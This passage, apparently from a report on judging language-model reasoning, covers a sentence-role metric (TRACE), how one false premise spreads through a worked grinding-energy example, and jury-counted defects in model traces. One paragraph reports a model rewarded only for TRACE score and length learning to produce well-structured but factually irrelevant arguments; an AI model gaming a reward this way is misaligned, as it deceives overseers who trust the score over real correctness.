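### Good form with wrong content

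In the reverse case, an answer looks well argued but has false content. Apart from *Ben 10*, many of the wrong answers in these tests are probably of this kind, since 72–97% of the wrong answers in the table had steps that matched their conclusion. When the steps match a wrong conclusion, the error must come earlier, from a false premise or a bad inference.

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, measure form directly. A small classifier labels each sentence of a trace by its role in the argument, such as evidence, a general principle, a claim, an expression of doubt or a check on progress. The score is then

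TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of acceptable combinations, averaged over all sentences. C is based on the changes from one sentence to the next and equals ½ × ((good − bad) ÷ total + 1), where moving from evidence to a claim counts as good and moving from one doubt to another counts as bad.

All four whale answers state a general principle, then a piece of evidence, then a claim. If the classifier labels them that way, V is 1. One of the two transitions is good and the other is neutral, so C is 0.75. Each answer then scores 0.925, higher than the average for any model on any benchmark in the study. TRACE can't distinguish the false premise from the true one, or the invalid inference from the valid one. A high score on a wrong answer therefore shows that the argument is well formed, which is a weaker property than validity.

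Even so, average scores follow accuracy quite closely. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the correlation was 0.741, though Kim and Yang had chosen the good and bad transitions partly to maximise it. But individual correct answers scored only 0.038 to 0.071 higher on average than wrong ones, depending on the subject.

Kim and Yang list several ways a wrong answer can get a high score: starting from a false premise and following valid steps, misreading the question, making an error in the last calculation, relying on outdated knowledge, or choosing the wrong option after correct reasoning. A correct answer can get a low score if the model guesses, recalls the answer from memory, or repeatedly expresses doubt along the way. Kim and Yang don't report how common each case is.

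In one training experiment, researchers rewarded a small model only for its TRACE score and the length of its reasoning, and it learned to write well-structured arguments that were factually irrelevant. Adding a reward for correct answers largely prevented this. With all three rewards, the model solved 84.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 77.9% when it was rewarded only for accuracy and length, so rewarding well-structured reasoning seems to help when correct answers are rewarded too.

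False content can also come from outside the model. In a 2026 experiment with economics exam questions, a misleading passage cut accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491, while coherence and consistency stayed about the same. Checking for internal contradictions offers little protection against such errors, because a model can argue consistently from a false source.

### How one false premise spreads

A false premise usually affects more than one step, because later steps build on it. An example in the jurors' instructions concerns the energy needed to grind particles from 1 millimetre to 0.05 millimetres. The model misstates Rittinger's law, which relates this energy to particle size. Steps 2 and 4 below are invented to complete the argument.

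| Step | True? | Follows from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By Rittinger's law, the energy is proportional to 1 ÷ √(final size). | no | (premise) |
| 2. The final size is a twentieth of the original. | yes | (premise) |
| 3. So the energy is √20, or about 4.5, times the baseline. | no | yes |
| 4. So a mill that can supply ten times the baseline is powerful enough. | no | yes |

Under the law, the energy is actually proportional to the difference between 1 ÷ (final size) and 1 ÷ (original size). That gives 20 − 1 = 19 times the baseline, so the mill isn't powerful enough. Steps 3 and 4 are false, but the model's reasoning from its formula was correct.

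The number of errors in this trace depends on how they are counted. A perfectly accurate fact-checker would report three factual errors. REVEAL's annotators assume earlier facts are true when they judge logic, so they would accept both inferences. The jurors must mark every step that relies on an error and give it the same severity as that error, so they would mark three fatal steps.

A fact-checker might be able to find the mistake only in the formula, because a reference book will include Rittinger's law but not whether this particular mill is powerful enough. The error may go unnoticed if the checker looks only at the final answer or if the model doesn't write the formula down. A logic check wouldn't find it, because every inference is valid.

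Of the 3,384 defects the jury found on AIME, 927 (27%) are cases of "extended reasoning on an uncorrected false premise", in which an error spreads to later steps. The jury flagged 8,711 different steps, about 2.6 per defect. Traces with wrong answers had five times as many defects as those with correct answers, but because errors can spread, they may not have contained five times as many separate mistakes.

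The same problem affects estimates of how often the two kinds of error overlap. A false premise can put wrong names and relations into every later step, and Drowzee would then record both wrong knowledge and faulty inference. Some of the 7.9–21.1% overlap may therefore come from responses with a single mistake.

One way to tell the errors apart is to correct the first false step and have the model continue, as ClinHallu does with its reference answers. If the model then calculates 19 and rejects the mill, the formula was the only error. If it still approves the mill, there is a second error that the first had hidden. This method requires finding the first false step and having a correct version of it. Finding that step can be difficult in Nemotron's traces, which average about 13,000 tokens.

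### Correct answers that rest on bad steps

Whether a faulty trace matters when the answer is right depends partly on what the user wants. Someone who needs only the number that solves a competition problem loses nothing if one step was wrong. Many defects are also part of working something out. In one trace, Nemotron wrote that a set with certain properties can't contain consecutive numbers, then corrected this in the next step to three consecutive numbers. The jury recorded this as a minor defect and classified 111 defects as errors that the model corrected before they could affect later steps.

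Wang and colleagues showed Nemotron its earlier trace and the jury's comments, and told it to solve each flagged problem again from scratch. Of the 505 flagged traces with correct answers, 487 led to a correct answer again, and 478 did when the model received only the locations of the defects, without explanations. This is some evidence that most of the correct answers weren't lucky, since many more should have changed if they had been. But the test was lenient, because the model could see its earlier solution, including the steps that had led to the right answer.

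Flagging correct answers can also introduce errors. The explanations helped Nemotron fix 181 of the 372 flagged wrong answers, but 18 correct answers became wrong. If a system retries every flagged trace, more than half of its retries go to answers that were already right.

The faulty steps matter much more to someone who will use the argument again. The lungs argument gives the right answer for whales but the wrong one for crocodiles. A student who learns a method from a worked solution, or an engineer who copies a formula into a spreadsheet, will apply it to cases where the errors don't cancel out. A model trained on the trace will do the same, which is why the jurors' scale treats a false general rule as fatal even when the answer is correct.

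In other cases the user asked for the argument itself. A proof with a gap doesn't establish the theorem, even if the theorem is true. A doctor may use a model's explanation of a diagnosis to decide which test to order next, so a false statement about ferritin could do harm even if the diagnosis of iron deficiency is right.
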